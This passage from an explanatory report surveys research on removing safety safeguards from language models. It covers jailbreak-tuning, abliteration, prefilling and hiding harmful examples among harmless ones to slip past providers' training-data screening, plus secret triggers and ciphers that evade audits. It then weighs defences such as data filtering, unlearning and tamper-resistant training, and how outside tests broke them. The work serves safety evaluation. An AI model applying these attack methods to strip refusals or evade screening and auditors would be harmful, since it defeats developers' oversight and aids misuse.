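| Jailbreak-tuning with a trigger phrase | 0.79 |
| Multilingual fine-tuning | 0.76 |
| Jailbreak-tuning with a style instruction | 0.76 |

Competing-objectives jailbreak-tuning was the strongest attack on 14 of the 21 models, but its average lead was small. LoRA did almost as well as full fine-tuning and needs less compute. The embedding attack was comparatively weak on the larger models. Fine-tuning on harmless data also raised the scores, though by less than fine-tuning on harmful data.

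The smallest models looked somewhat more resistant, mainly because their answers were worse. After the malicious attacks, Qwen3-0.6B-Base averaged 0.76 and Qwen3-8B-Base averaged 0.84, yet they refused at nearly the same rate. Refusal training had no consistent effect. The Qwen3 chat models scored lower after attacks than their base models, while the Llama 3 chat models generally scored higher than theirs because they gave better answers.

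In a smaller experiment with 30 trials per attack, larger models were no safer than smaller ones. LoRA fine-tuning on harmful data brought Qwen3-32B to 0.86 and Llama-3-70B-Instruct to 0.93, compared with 0.81 and 0.83 for the 8-billion-parameter models in the same families. Competing-objectives jailbreak-tuning brought Qwen3-32B to 0.88, about the same as Qwen3-8B. The experiment covered only two larger models, with at most two attacks on each, and both are far smaller than the largest open-weight releases.

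The exact scores are also somewhat uncertain. Choosing the best of 40 noisy results tends to overstate an attack's strength a little. The researchers measured MMLU-Pro on 560 questions, which gives each score a standard error of about 2 percentage points. For a model that starts at 45%, the permitted loss is only 4.5 points, so some attacks may have met or missed the limit by chance. Neither problem is large enough to explain scores this high on every model.

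### Why compliance is not enough

When Hossain and colleagues removed the limit on how much ability the model could lose and searched only for the highest StrongREJECT score, full fine-tuning cut Qwen3-8B's MMLU-Pro accuracy from 59% to 18%, compared with about 10% for guessing. The altered model readily answered harmful requests, but a model that has lost most of its general knowledge and reasoning is unlikely to be much help with a difficult task.

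StrongREJECT can miss this because it rates how specific and convincing an answer is without checking that it is correct. *Illusory Safety* (Murphy, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues, 2025), an interim report on jailbreak-tuning by the research nonprofit FAR.AI, reports the same problem. One altered version of a 70-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 model scored over 93% for harmfulness and refused only 1.7% of requests, but when the researchers read its answers, they found that it had stopped reasoning and the answers were much worse.

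A fine-tuned model therefore needs a benchmark check, just as an abliterated one does, and a single general test can catch severe damage. In TamperBench, when a model's MMLU-Pro score fell by at least 10%, its scores for instruction-following, conversation, mathematics and coding also fell by at least 10% in 79–89% of cases. But a model that passes such a check may still have lost some of its dangerous abilities, or may never have had any.

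### Defences and weak attacks

TamperBench also covers defences that developers can apply before releasing a model. These are training methods meant to reduce the effect of later tampering on the model's refusals.

The five published defended versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct did little better than the original. CRL reduced the average score after harmless fine-tuning from 0.35 to 0.26, but the average after malicious attacks stayed at 0.85. TAR lowered the worst-case score by 0.12, but it also lowered the model's MMLU-Pro score from about 45% to 18% before any attack. Part of that drop came from answers in the wrong format, but the score was still only 24% with more lenient grading.

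The main results use GPT-4o mini to grade answers, but TAR looks better with a different judge. A smaller model trained for grading gave TAR an average score of 0.41 after malicious attacks, compared with 0.76 for the undefended model. Some of that gain is real, since TAR refused 38% of requests after attacks and the undefended model refused 10%, but the rest could reflect lost ability.

Hossain and colleagues then applied seven defences to each of three 8-billion-parameter models. Four of the defences left the average harm score after malicious attacks within 0.04 of the undefended score on both chat models. TAR reduced it from 0.85 to 0.79 on one model and had no effect on the other two. CTRL and T-Vaccine cut the Llama models' MMLU-Pro scores to below 10%, yet the models' harm scores were still at least 0.70. The researchers used each defence's default settings. Ordinary training on the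 data used for CTRL did similar damage, so better settings might improve CTRL's result.

Researchers tuned two defences, Booster and a version of TAR, against a deliberately weak attack that used at most 64 training steps and mostly harmless data. On Qwen3-8B, Booster reduced the score after this attack from 0.56 to 0.07. Against the full-strength LoRA attack, no version of either defence kept the score below 0.82 on any of the three models. A developer who ran only the weak attack could reasonably have concluded that Booster made Qwen3-8B safe.

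A failed fine-tuning attack on an undefended model, like a failed abliteration, is weak evidence that the model is robust. Murphy and colleagues varied the training settings on two 8-billion-parameter models and found that all nine attacks they tried did little harm at the weakest settings and close to maximum harm at the strongest. Even 40 trials of these attacks give only a lower bound on what a determined attacker could achieve, and none of them was abliteration.

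Hossain and colleagues tested only defences that protect refusals. Those that keep harmful knowledge out of the model may hold up differently.

### Fine-tuning through an API

A provider that fine-tunes a closed model for a customer can inspect the training examples, compare the model before and after training, and filter its output.

In 2025, Murphy and colleagues at FAR.AI used jailbreak-tuning on models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, and showed that the providers' checks gave little protection at the time. OpenAI's service and Amazon Bedrock, which offered Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku, screened training data for harmful content. The researchers got past the screening by hiding a few harmful examples among many harmless ones. Google's Vertex AI did not screen the data.

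In the interim report, the models refused almost every request before fine-tuning, and none scored above 6% for harmfulness. After fine-tuning, all of them scored over 80%. The full paper found that competing-objectives jailbreak-tuning consistently came close to the maximum score, while the prompt-only jailbreaks it tested stayed below 0.6. Three of the four OpenAI models tested roughly kept their MMLU scores, but GPT-4.1 mini lost some ability. The average job cost about $50 and took 1.5 to 4 hours. The paper's jobs on open-weight models took 15 minutes on average, using data-centre processors.

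These results concern single questions and answers, mostly with training data from one source, and the automated judge did not check whether the answers were correct. They still show that refusal training is no more durable in a closed model than in an open one once a customer can retrain the closed model. The interim report adds that a simple filter on the retrained models' replies would have stopped these particular attacks.

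Screening the training data is harder because a dataset can be dangerous even when each example looks harmless. Egler and colleagues built an AI agent based on Claude Sonnet 4 that reads the training data, questions the model before and after fine-tuning, and gives the job a risk score. They tested it on eight attacks that ordinary content filters had missed and on five harmless fine-tuning jobs, auditing each 20 times.

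With its best set of tools, the agent detected 56.2% of the attacks at a false-alarm rate of 1%. A standard safety benchmark run on the altered model detected only 19.4%, because some models misbehaved only when a request contained a secret trigger or used a cipher. The agent could often find the trigger or learn the cipher from the training data.

The 56.2% detection rate is fragile because it was measured at a 1% false-alarm rate, which means about one mistake in only 100 audits of harmless jobs. When no false alarms were allowed, the agent detected only 6.2% of attacks with the same set of tools, although it detected 45.3% with a smaller set. Even a reliable 1% false-alarm rate would be awkward for a large provider. If one job in 1,000 were malicious, the agent would catch about 56 of the 100 attacks in 100,000 jobs and wrongly flag about 1,000 harmless jobs.

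OpenAI stopped accepting new fine-tuning customers on its self-serve platform in May 2026, and existing customers won't be able to start new jobs from 6 January 2027. On 14 January, it plans to shut down GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, two of the models FAR.AI attacked, along with all fine-tuned versions of them. OpenAI's notice doesn't include a reason for ending the fine-tuning service, so the closure isn't evidence that the company considered fine-tuning unsafe.

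When Amazon Bedrock opened Claude 3 Haiku fine-tuning to all customers, it was the only fully managed service for fine-tuning Claude models, according to AWS's *Fine-tuning for Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku in Amazon Bedrock* (2024). AWS's *Model lifecycle (Legacy)* shows that the model entered legacy status in most regions in March 2026, which ruled out new fine-tuning jobs there, and that AWS withdrew it from those regions in September. Google still offers fine-tuning for Gemini models, and Google Cloud's *Tune Gemini models by using supervised fine-tuning* uses the newer Gemini 3.5 Flash as an example. FAR.AI's results do not cover that model or any checks Google has added since, so a current assessment would need new tests.

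## Measuring dangerous capability after safeguards are removed

A model that no longer refuses can help an attacker only as far as its abilities allow. Before publishing the weights, a developer therefore needs to know how capable the model is without refusals and how much more capable an attacker could make it with further training.

### Exposing a capability and adding one

Removing refusals exposes abilities that the model already has. In *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025) abliterated Llama-3.1-8B. Its compliance with requests about biological weapons rose from 0% to 98%, while its accuracy on WMDP-bio, a multiple-choice test of biological knowledge, rose only from 73% to 74%.

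Training can also add abilities. An attacker might train a model on specialist material or teach it to use a tool such as a web browser. Training might even restore knowledge that the developer kept out of the original data. AISI's *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026) found that, in protein models, the effects of such filtering do not necessarily survive fine-tuning.

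A tester can separate the effect of removing refusals from the effect of further training by comparing three versions of a model. Suppose the released version scores 0% on a test because it refuses every question, a version without refusals scores 30%, and a version that has also had specialist training scores 38%. Removing refusals exposed 30 percentage points of ability, and the training added 8. This split is approximate, because training can also help a model make better use of abilities it already had. It is still useful, because removing refusals takes little work, whereas adding ability can take expertise, data and a lot of computing.

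Elicitation means trying to bring out a model's full ability. If testers don't try hard enough, the score will be lower than an attacker could achieve, and the developer may underestimate the risk of publishing the weights.

### The safety gap

Dombrowski and colleagues, who work at FAR.AI, combine a model's knowledge and its willingness to help into one number, which they call effective dangerous capability:

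effective dangerous capability = accuracy on questions about dangerous subjects × rate of compliance with dangerous requests

The safety gap is the change in this number when a tester removes the safeguards:

safety gap = (accuracy × compliance) after removal − (accuracy × compliance) before removal

Suppose a model answers 70% of the knowledge questions correctly, and removing its refusals raises its compliance from 5% to 95%. The safety gap is 0.7 × 0.95 − 0.7 × 0.05 = 0.665 − 0.035 = 0.63.

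The toolkit measures accuracy on WMDP, which has nearly 4,000 multiple-choice questions about biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. Most of the questions are harmless in themselves, so models rarely refuse them. Even when a model would refuse, the software gets an answer by comparing the probabilities of A, B, C and D as the first token of the reply and taking the most probable letter. A tester can't do this through an API that blocks the questions or withholds the probabilities.

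To measure compliance, Dombrowski and colleagues used a language model to generate open-ended harmful questions, including 283 about biological weapons. They then used the StrongREJECT judge to classify each reply as complying or refusing. A direct test of dangerous capability would compare the model's replies to dangerous questions with expert answers. They knew of no such test and noted that publishing one could itself be a security risk.

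### Llama results by model size

The table shows the biology results for Llama 3 models after abliteration and after fine-tuning on a small set of harmful examples. Each score is the published accuracy rate multiplied by the published compliance rate. Because of rounding, the gaps may differ by 0.01 from the difference between the scores shown.

| Llama 3 model | Accuracy before | Score before | Score after abliteration | Gap | Score after fine-tuning | Gap |
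|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1B | 57% | 0.01 | 0.38 | 0.36 | 0.33 | 0.32 |
| 3B | 66% | 0.02 | 0.56 | 0.54 | 0.47 | 0.45 |
| 8B | 73% | 0.00 | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| 70B (version 3.1) | 83% | 0.32 | 0.82 | 0.50 | 0.66 | 0.34 |
| 70B (version 3.3) | 82% | 0.15 | 0.81 | 0.66 | 0.64 | 0.49 |
| 405B | 85% | 0.03 | not tested | not tested | 0.68 | 0.65 |

Dombrowski and colleagues conclude that the safety gap widens as models get larger. The gap is wider for the largest models than for the smallest, but it doesn't widen at every step. After abliteration, the 8B model has a wider gap than either 70B model. The 70B models gave more dangerous help afterwards, but they had also complied more often beforehand, 39% of the time for version 3.1 and 18% for version 3.3.

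The gap between a model's scores before and after safeguards are removed measures how much capability the safeguards suppressed. A small gap is not necessarily reassuring, because a knowledgeable model that never refused anything would have a gap of zero. The score after removal is more informative for deciding whether to publish weights, and in the Llama family it generally rises with model size.

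Greater knowledge explains only part of that rise. From the 1B to the 8B model, accuracy after abliteration rose by about a third (56% to 74%), while compliance rose by nearly half (67% to 98%). Either abliteration worked better on the larger model, or the smaller one gave more answers that the judge considered useless.

The method of removal also affects the result. The 8B model scored 0.73 after abliteration and 0.53 after fine-tuning, so a tester who tried only fine-tuning would have underestimated the model's score by more than a quarter. The 405B model was too large for the toolkit on the researchers' hardware. They fine-tuned a lower-precision version separately but could not produce a good abliterated one, so the model's score of 0.68 may well be too low. *A Toolkit for Estimating the Safety-Gap* (2025), their summary of the work, adds that the toolkit has only these two removal methods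 and that its small datasets may not bring out everything a model can do.

A gap can be negative. Fine-tuning the smallest Qwen 2.5 model on the harmful examples lowered its compliance from 74% to 51% and its accuracy from 51% to 45%, for a gap of about −0.15. The training probably damaged the model, which had few refusals to remove, rather than making it meaningfully safer.

### Why multiple-choice accuracy is a weak proxy for harm

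Recognizing the right answer among four is much easier than planning an experiment, carrying it out and working out why it failed. Random guessing scores 25% on average on a four-option test, so a model that knew nothing but always complied would have an effective dangerous capability of about 0.25.

Multiple-choice accuracy can also miss damage that removing safeguards does to a model's written answers. Fine-tuning on harmful examples left the 8B Llama model's WMDP-bio score at 73%, but the rated quality of its answers to harmless trivia questions fell from 93% to 70%. After abliteration, the quality rating was 92%.

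Scores can also overstate a model's capability when test questions resemble its training data, as *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) points out. WMDP is public, so later models may have seen its questions.

Multiplying the two rates is also a problem because accuracy is measured on mostly harmless questions and compliance on dangerous ones. Nobody checks whether the answers to the dangerous questions are correct. Dombrowski and colleagues acknowledge that the product is only a proxy, and that it will be too high if models are worse at answering dangerous questions than harmless ones.

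Open-ended questions do not automatically solve this, because the answers need grading. *Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning On Safeguarded Outputs* (Kaunismaa, Griffin and colleagues, 2026) tested two automatic graders on chemistry answers with deliberately introduced mistakes. A grader that counted expected technical terms caught 10.5% of the mistakes, while one that compared each part of an answer with reference answers caught 50.9%. When judging which of two answers was better, the second grader agreed with human experts 88% of the time and the first 75%, but choosing the longer answer agreed with them 72% of the time. A single mistake can ruin a chemical procedure, so even the better grader could rate a useless answer highly.

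The safety gap is most useful for showing whether safeguards removed knowledge from a model or only made the model withhold it. The safeguards on these models clearly left the knowledge in place. The size of the gap is much less useful for estimating how much harm someone could do with the model.

### OpenAI's malicious fine-tuning of gpt-oss

OpenAI went further before releasing gpt-oss-120b by trying to make the model as dangerous as it could in biology and cybersecurity. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) call this malicious fine-tuning in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, which OpenAI published on 5 August 2025. It appears to be the first published study of this kind that a developer conducted before a release, and its authors mention that they had little earlier work to draw on.

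"Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs" assumes an attacker with technical expertise, good training software, the ability to collect specialist data and a computing budget of perhaps seven figures in US dollars. This attacker could train gpt-oss much further but could not build a comparable model from scratch.

The researchers played this attacker using OpenAI's own system for reinforcement learning, a form of training in which the model tries tasks, receives a score for each attempt and becomes more likely to repeat what scored well. They trained the model in two ways:

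- **Anti-refusal training** rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests. Refusals fell to nearly 0%, and the model could keep its scores on ordinary benchmarks such as GPQA.
- **Specialist training** aimed to add ability. For biology, the model practised on specialist tasks while using a web browser, with extra practice at finding errors in laboratory protocols, its weakest area. For cybersecurity, it practised on 264 capture-the-flag challenges, hacking puzzles in which the solver has to find a hidden piece of text.

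They compared the results with OpenAI o3, then one of the company's strongest models, and with three open-weight models, DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking. They also referred to the "High" level in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on severe risks. In biology, a model reaches that level if it can give novices meaningful help creating known biological threats, beyond what they could get elsewhere.

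### Biology results

The clearest change was on a set of long written questions about creating biological threats. The released model scored 0 because it refused to answer. After malicious fine-tuning, it scored above the expert baseline of about 20%. Testing only the released model would not have revealed this ability.

Finding errors in laboratory protocols was harder. Even after the targeted practice, the model scored below the expert baseline of 54%, which was the 80th percentile of the experts' scores. The fine-tuned model beat o3 on one of the biology tests, by one point, and scored lower on the rest. On four further tests that OpenAI ran with SecureBio, it scored about the same as o3 on average and roughly 3 to 5 points higher than DeepSeek R1-0528 with a browser.

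Wallace and colleagues attribute most of the improvement in biology to the anti-refusal training and the browser. Much of the ability they measured was therefore either already in the model or gained by looking things up. An attacker could get at least the ability already in the model on far less than a seven-figure budget.

The comparison with other open-weight models was less clear-cut than the overall conclusion suggests. On most tests, another open-weight model already scored at or near the level of gpt-oss. But both the released and the fine-tuned gpt-oss significantly outscored the other open-weight models on a new set of troubleshooting questions, based on protocols that experts had used themselves and that were not available online. Models were less likely to have seen the answers to these questions, so the result deserves some weight.

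### Cybersecurity results

Malicious fine-tuning improved performance much less in cybersecurity. The score on professional-level capture-the-flag challenges rose slightly, but within the margin of error, and every version of gpt-oss scored below o3. The researchers also tested the models on five simulated networks where an attack required several linked steps. No model succeeded on any of them without hints.

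The original model never refused these tasks, so anti-refusal training had nothing to expose. The browser didn't help much either. The fine-tuned model did not try to use it 74% of the time, and it found something useful only 4% of the time. Most failures came from general weaknesses as an agent, such as managing time badly, misusing tools or abandoning a promising approach too soon.

An attacker can also keep trying. Wallace and colleagues measured pass@k, the share of challenges that a model solves at least once in k attempts, and fitted this curve to the results:

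pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^(k^α)

Here p is the chance of success on one attempt. If α is 1, this is the ordinary formula for independent attempts. A smaller α means that repeated attempts tend to fail in the same way. If α were 0.3, 367 attempts would help only as much as about 6 independent ones.

The researchers estimated from the fitted curve that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve 75% of the professional set. They call the estimate naive, and it extrapolates well beyond the number of attempts they made. That many attempts may be feasible for a well-resourced group searching open-source code for flaws on its own machines, but much less so against a live system.

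### Where the tests may have fallen short

The authors acknowledge that they may have underestimated the model's capabilities. Their training sets were small and included many cryptography puzzles but no real, previously unknown software flaws. The scaffolds, the programs that let a model use tools and organize its work, were simple. OpenAI had also filtered some hazardous biology out of the original training data, and further training on that material might have raised the scores again.

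The researchers also tried other ways to improve the cybersecurity results, including training on successful solutions and having the model choose among several possible next steps. None added more than four percentage points. This makes a large, easily found improvement less likely, but better data or a better scaffold might still produce a large one.

Wallace and colleagues lacked the capacity to fine-tune all the rival open-weight models, so they compared their most dangerous version of gpt-oss with rivals closer to their released state. This overstates gpt-oss's lead, so the case that releasing it added little is stronger than the comparison suggests. However, small training sets and simple scaffolds would lead the study to underestimate how dangerous gpt-oss was in absolute terms.

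OpenAI's *gpt-oss model card* reports that the company's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that the model did not reach "High" in either field. METR (2025), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed the method before the release and made 17 recommendations. OpenAI counted 9 as adopted. In its table, METR lists 8 as implemented, including 5 of the 6 it considered most urgent, and the sixth as only partly addressed.

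That sixth recommendation was to publish clear criteria for "High" and the reasons for them. OpenAI told METR that it had set internal thresholds for biology and chemistry in advance, but did not share them. This is a significant weakness because o3, the model used for comparison, was close to the "High" threshold. METR notes that o3 had already beaten the expert baseline on all but one of OpenAI's four earlier biology evaluations, the test of finding errors in protocols. A model that performs about as well as o3 could therefore be quite near the threshold, and outsiders can't tell how near.

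METR's review was narrow. OpenAI considered only recommendations that it could carry out within 14 business days, and did not ask METR about attackers with more resources than the study assumed. The study would not cover, for instance, new weights that a biology company published after extensively retraining the model for legitimate work. METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement and removed one passage at OpenAI's request, but did not change its conclusions.

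### Why the comparisons are out of date

The study compared gpt-oss with the models of mid-2025, and both closed and open models have since improved greatly. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) treats all three models in that family, including the cheapest, as "High" in both biology and cybersecurity. OpenAI describes GPT-6 Astra as its first model to reach "Critical", the level above "High", in cybersecurity. A score below o3's is now weak evidence of how a model compares with the best available.

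Open-weight models have also improved. In results that Amazon (2026) published alongside its own open-weight model, Ergo, Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 63.3% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of agents working on a computer's command line. GPT-6 Astra scored 58.3% and the older GPT-5.5 scored 13.1%. Closed models still lead clearly on other tests. On a related test of scientific tasks, Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 35.7% and GPT-6 Astra scored 67.9%.

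These bear directly on the cybersecurity findings, although they are not tests of dangerous capability. Wallace and colleagues found that gpt-oss failed mostly because it was a poor agent, and newer open-weight models are much better agents. TechInformed reported in 2026 that one of them, Kimi K3, completed a simulated network attack. The simulation was not one of the five that gpt-oss failed, so the results aren't directly comparable, but assuming that open-weight models can't carry out such attacks would now be wrong.

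Even the worst-case estimate for gpt-oss can become outdated. The model's weights have not changed, but attackers now have better scaffolds and stronger models to work with. Kaunismaa and colleagues showed that an attacker can train open models on the outputs of guarded ones.

### Tests of newer models

As in TamperBench, refusals gave little protection in a test of Kimi K3.1 Pro, one of the newest open-weight models. *A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards* (Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine, November 2026) reports that the model complied with 0.3% of direct requests for help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks, and with up to 99.4% when the researchers prefilled the start of its answer. If prefilling leaves the model's knowledge intact, its safety gap is almost as large as its accuracy, however high or low that accuracy is.

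Because safeguards are this easy to remove, the main uncertainty is how much a newer model knows and can do, and developers' own tests have become less reassuring on this point. Meta's *Muse Spark Contemplating Safety & Preparedness Report* covers a closed model offered through the company's chat service. When Meta tested the model without safeguards, it could not rule out "high risk" in chemistry and biology, and it relied on its safeguards to bring the risk down to "moderate or lower".

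In October 2026 Meta released the weights of a related model, Muse Spark Open. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) states that the model had additional safety training and met the company's thresholds for release. The announcement does not describe tests with refusals removed and leaves the detailed results to the model card. The closed model's result may not apply to the open one, since their abilities may differ. But a finding of "moderate or lower" that depends on refusals or server-side filters would not hold once the weights were public.

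The same reasoning applies to specialized biology models, which work with biological sequences and often have no refusals to remove. *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (2025) assumes that attackers will fine-tune such models on public biological data or draw on their internal activations. A test of the released version may therefore miss most of the risk, because an attacker could add dangerous capabilities to it.

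## Safeguards built to survive changes to the weights

Refusal training leaves a model's knowledge in place, so researchers have tried three ways to build more durable safeguards into the weights. A developer can keep dangerous material out of the training data, try to erase the knowledge afterwards, or simulate attacks during training so that real ones work less well.

### Filtering the training data

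A model picks up most of its facts in pretraining, the first stage of training, in which it learns to predict text from a huge collection of documents. Filtering removes chosen documents before this stage starts. An attacker who wants the model to have the missing knowledge must train the model on it or supply it in the prompt.

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens, with and without material related to biological threats. Their filter has two stages:

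1. **Keyword list.** A language model extracted technical terms from 24,453 biology documents. Any training document with fewer than two of these terms stayed in, which cleared about 92% of the pretraining documents by simple text search.
2. **Classifier.** A small model, trained on about 198,000 labelled documents, read the remaining documents and removed those it judged too close to the dangerous subject.

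The whole filtering process used less than 1% of the computing needed to train the model. But the pretraining data for the filtered models went through only the first filtering stage, which removed every document the keyword list caught, 8.42% of the total. Only one version used the classifier, in a shorter final stage of training, where it cut the share of documents removed from 9.36% to 4.96%. The main results therefore come from a coarse filter that also removed a lot of harmless science.

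The researchers found that always picking the longest answer scores 46% on WMDP-bio, the test they used to measure dangerous knowledge, so they dropped the questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also made a harder version in which the model rates each answer separately, without seeing the alternatives. On that version, the filtered models did no better than chance. Filtering did not appear to lower their scores on general knowledge, common sense and reading.

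O'Brien and colleagues attacked the models by fine-tuning them for two passes over the same 24,453 documents. This took about 305 million tokens, 10,000 steps and 17 hours on two data-centre processors. The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much of this training as the best earlier defences, which developers apply after pretraining. Fine-tuning on ordinary encyclopedia text did not raise the filtered models' scores on biological threats.

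These are the best results so far for any safeguard in the weights, but they have limits. The researchers report the average of four fine-tuning runs, whereas an attacker would keep the most successful one. They also deliberately kept the models weak, stopping training once the unfiltered version passed 50% on WMDP-bio. A larger model might learn more from the few relevant documents that a filter misses.

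### Dangerous information in the prompt

Filtering does not stop a model from using information that someone gives it. O'Brien and colleagues had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers, then tested the models with and without the abstract in the prompt. The filtered models did well when they had the abstract. Combining filtering with an unlearning method made the models worse at using the abstract, but no combination withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the text.

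O'Brien and colleagues reply that someone who can find the right paper can also read it, so the model may add little. This is fair for a single fact in an abstract, but less convincing for a task that requires finding and combining many papers. Casper and colleagues note that human experts are better than non-experts at searching the web for answers in their field, and suggest that the same may be true of models. If so, a filtered model with a search tool would still be less useful to an attacker than an unfiltered one, but they know of no direct test of this in large models.

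Filtering also seems to work better on knowledge than on behaviour. Other researchers removed toxic and generally harmful text from training data, and the resulting models were sometimes easier to jailbreak than unfiltered ones. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that technical facts come from a small set of documents, while a model can be rude or agree to a harmful request without any precise knowledge. *A Granular Study of Safety Pretraining* (2025) used abliteration on seven models trained with different mixtures of safety methods. Models that relied on refusal training alone were the most fragile, while those that combined filtering with rewritten documents and labelled text were partly resistant.

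### Why less biology data made no clear difference to gpt-oss

OpenAI's experience with gpt-oss seems to contradict *Deep Ignorance*. The company cut several biology datasets in the model's pretraining data by about half and reused GPT-4o's filters for removing hazardous chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear material.

To test whether halving the biology data had removed much knowledge from gpt-oss, Wallace and colleagues compared it with o4-mini, an OpenAI model that performs about as well on general benchmarks but whose biology data the company had not halved. After the same anti-refusal training, the two models performed similarly on biology, which suggests that the halving had not removed much knowledge.

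Both results can be right, mainly because removing half the documents on a subject is very different from removing nearly all of them. If 200 documents in the training data explain a technique, removing half leaves 100, which may be plenty for a large model to learn from, while a filter that catches 99% leaves 2. The keyword list in *Deep Ignorance* was designed to miss as little as possible, even if that meant removing harmless documents.

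The tests also differed. O'Brien and colleagues mostly tested whether small models could recall specific facts without help. OpenAI's biology tests included planning and troubleshooting, where a much more capable model can make up for some missing facts by reasoning. OpenAI had also trained gpt-oss to use a web browser, and the malicious fine-tuning aimed to make it better at browsing. *Deep Ignorance* shows that outside information can get around filtering.

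OpenAI's comparison is also less direct. O'Brien and colleagues trained otherwise identical models on filtered and unfiltered data, while gpt-oss and o4-mini are separate models that may differ in other ways, so a modest effect could easily go unnoticed. The comparison also concerns only the halving, so it provides little evidence of what the filters for hazardous material achieved.

Casper and colleagues conclude that filtering training data can work, but that its success may depend heavily on how the developer does it. They add that developers often don't document how much data they removed, which makes comparisons difficult. A developer's claim that it filtered its training data is therefore weak evidence of safety without the amount removed and a test of what the model still knows. It is also unclear how well filtering would work in cybersecurity, where attackers and defenders need much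 of the same knowledge.

### Unlearning

Unlearning starts from a finished model, which makes it much cheaper to try than retraining from scratch. The developer collects a forget set of text about the dangerous subject and a retain set of other text, then trains the model to reduce a combined loss:

loss = forgetting loss on the forget set + λ × retention loss on the retain set

The forgetting loss is high while the model can still handle the dangerous text normally. The retention loss rises when the model's handling of other text changes, and λ balances the two losses.

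Unlearning methods differ mainly in the forgetting loss. Some push the activations that dangerous text produces towards random values. Circuit breaking, the method O'Brien and colleagues combined with filtering, uses LoRA to make these activations perpendicular to those the same text produced before training. Later layers then receive scrambled activations and can't continue the calculation properly.

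The weakness is that scrambling a signal may leave the underlying knowledge intact. O'Brien and colleagues took models protected by circuit breaking and fine-tuned them on encyclopedia text, and the protection quickly stopped working. The training probably restored access to knowledge that was still in the weights, since the text was not about biological threats and is unlikely to have taught the models the answers. An attacker may therefore not need any dangerous data to reverse unlearning, and someone adapting the model for ordinary work could reverse it by accident.

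### Training against simulated tampering

The third approach tries to make the safeguard itself hard to remove. The best-known example is Tampering Attack Resistance (TAR), which Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*. It works as follows:

1. The developer applies an ordinary safeguard, such as unlearning.
2. The software simulates an attack by fine-tuning the model on dangerous material for a short time.
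3. It measures how much dangerous ability the attacked version has regained.
4. It goes back to the weights from before the attack and adjusts them so that a similar attack would achieve less, while penalizing damage to other abilities.

The software repeats the last three steps hundreds of times with different simulated attacks. In simplified form, it looks for weights θ that minimize:

λ₁ × average harm(attack(θ)) + λ₂ × damage(θ)

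TAR measures harm after the attack and damage to the model's general abilities before it. Calculating exactly how each original weight affects the outcome would mean tracing its influence through every step of the attack, so TAR treats the change made by the attack as fixed.

The definition of harm mattered a great deal. When Tamirisa and colleagues trained the model to maximize the attacker's loss, the training disrupted only the first few steps of the simulated attack, which then recovered. When they instead trained the attacked version to be as uncertain as possible about the next word, the training eventually blocked the attack at every step.

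The table shows their biology results for Llama-3-8B-Instruct, averaged over 26 fine-tuning attacks that ran for 500 steps by default. RMU and LLMU are unlearning methods, and random guessing scores 25%.

| Safeguard | General knowledge | Dangerous subject, before attack | Dangerous subject, after attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.3% | 70.5% | 70.5% |
| LLMU | 65.5% | 29.9% | 61.3% |
| RMU | 65.8% | 31.2% | 64.9% |
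| TAR | 54.7% | 28.1% | 35.2% |

Unlearning lowered general knowledge by less than 2 points, but the attacks restored most of what it had suppressed, about 86% for RMU. TAR resisted the attacks far better but lowered general knowledge by 12.6 points. Across biology, chemistry and cybersecurity, that loss averaged 10.6 points, which is a lot for a developer whose model has to compete with others.

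TAR was less effective at preserving refusals. After fine-tuning attacks, jailbreaks succeeded 63.9% of the time, compared with 72.5% for the ordinary model. The model's conversation score fell from 8.1 to 6.3 out of 10.

SEAM and AntiDote are newer variations on this idea. SEAM tries to arrange the weights so that any gradient step during fine-tuning that improves the model's harmful answers also worsens its harmless ones, leaving an attacker with a broken model. AntiDote, by Sanyal, Ray and Mandal, trains the model against a second network that learns to generate malicious LoRA weights.

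### The gap between defenders' claims and outside tests

Casper and colleagues reviewed research on unlearning and tamper-resistant training. Papers that introduce these defences often report that a model withstands fine-tuning on thousands or tens of thousands of examples. When other researchers attack the same kinds of defence, the strongest resistance Casper and colleagues know of lasts several hundred steps.

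The two figures use different units, which exaggerates the gap. One step usually processes a batch of examples, so 300 steps of 32 examples each would cover 9,600 examples. But some claims were also in steps, and TAR's developers claimed resistance for up to 5,000 steps in the version that Qi, Wei and colleagues (2025) examined in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*.

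Qi and colleagues tested TAR and an earlier defence, RepNoise, which pushes activations for harmful text towards random noise. They repeated the original attacks on RepNoise with its developers' own code, settings and data, changing only the order of the training examples, which they shuffled differently in each of five runs. At two of the learning rates they tried, the most successful run made the defended model almost as harmful as an undefended model given the same attack. TAR also failed in some runs when they repeated its developers' attacks with different random seeds.

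The defenders' original figures fell within the range that Qi and colleagues observed, so they were not wrong, but each was a single draw from a wide distribution. If an attack succeeds in one run out of five, an attacker who repeats it five times has about a 67% chance of at least one success. Small changes to the training software, its settings or the format of the test questions also weakened the defences.

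The 10,000-step figure in *Deep Ignorance* also comes from the defence's own developers, and the paper shares its first two authors with the review by Casper and colleagues. There is good reason to expect filtering to last longer than unlearning, because the attacker has to teach the model something new. Still, the exact number deserves the same caution until other teams have attacked the filtered models as persistently as Qi and colleagues attacked TAR.

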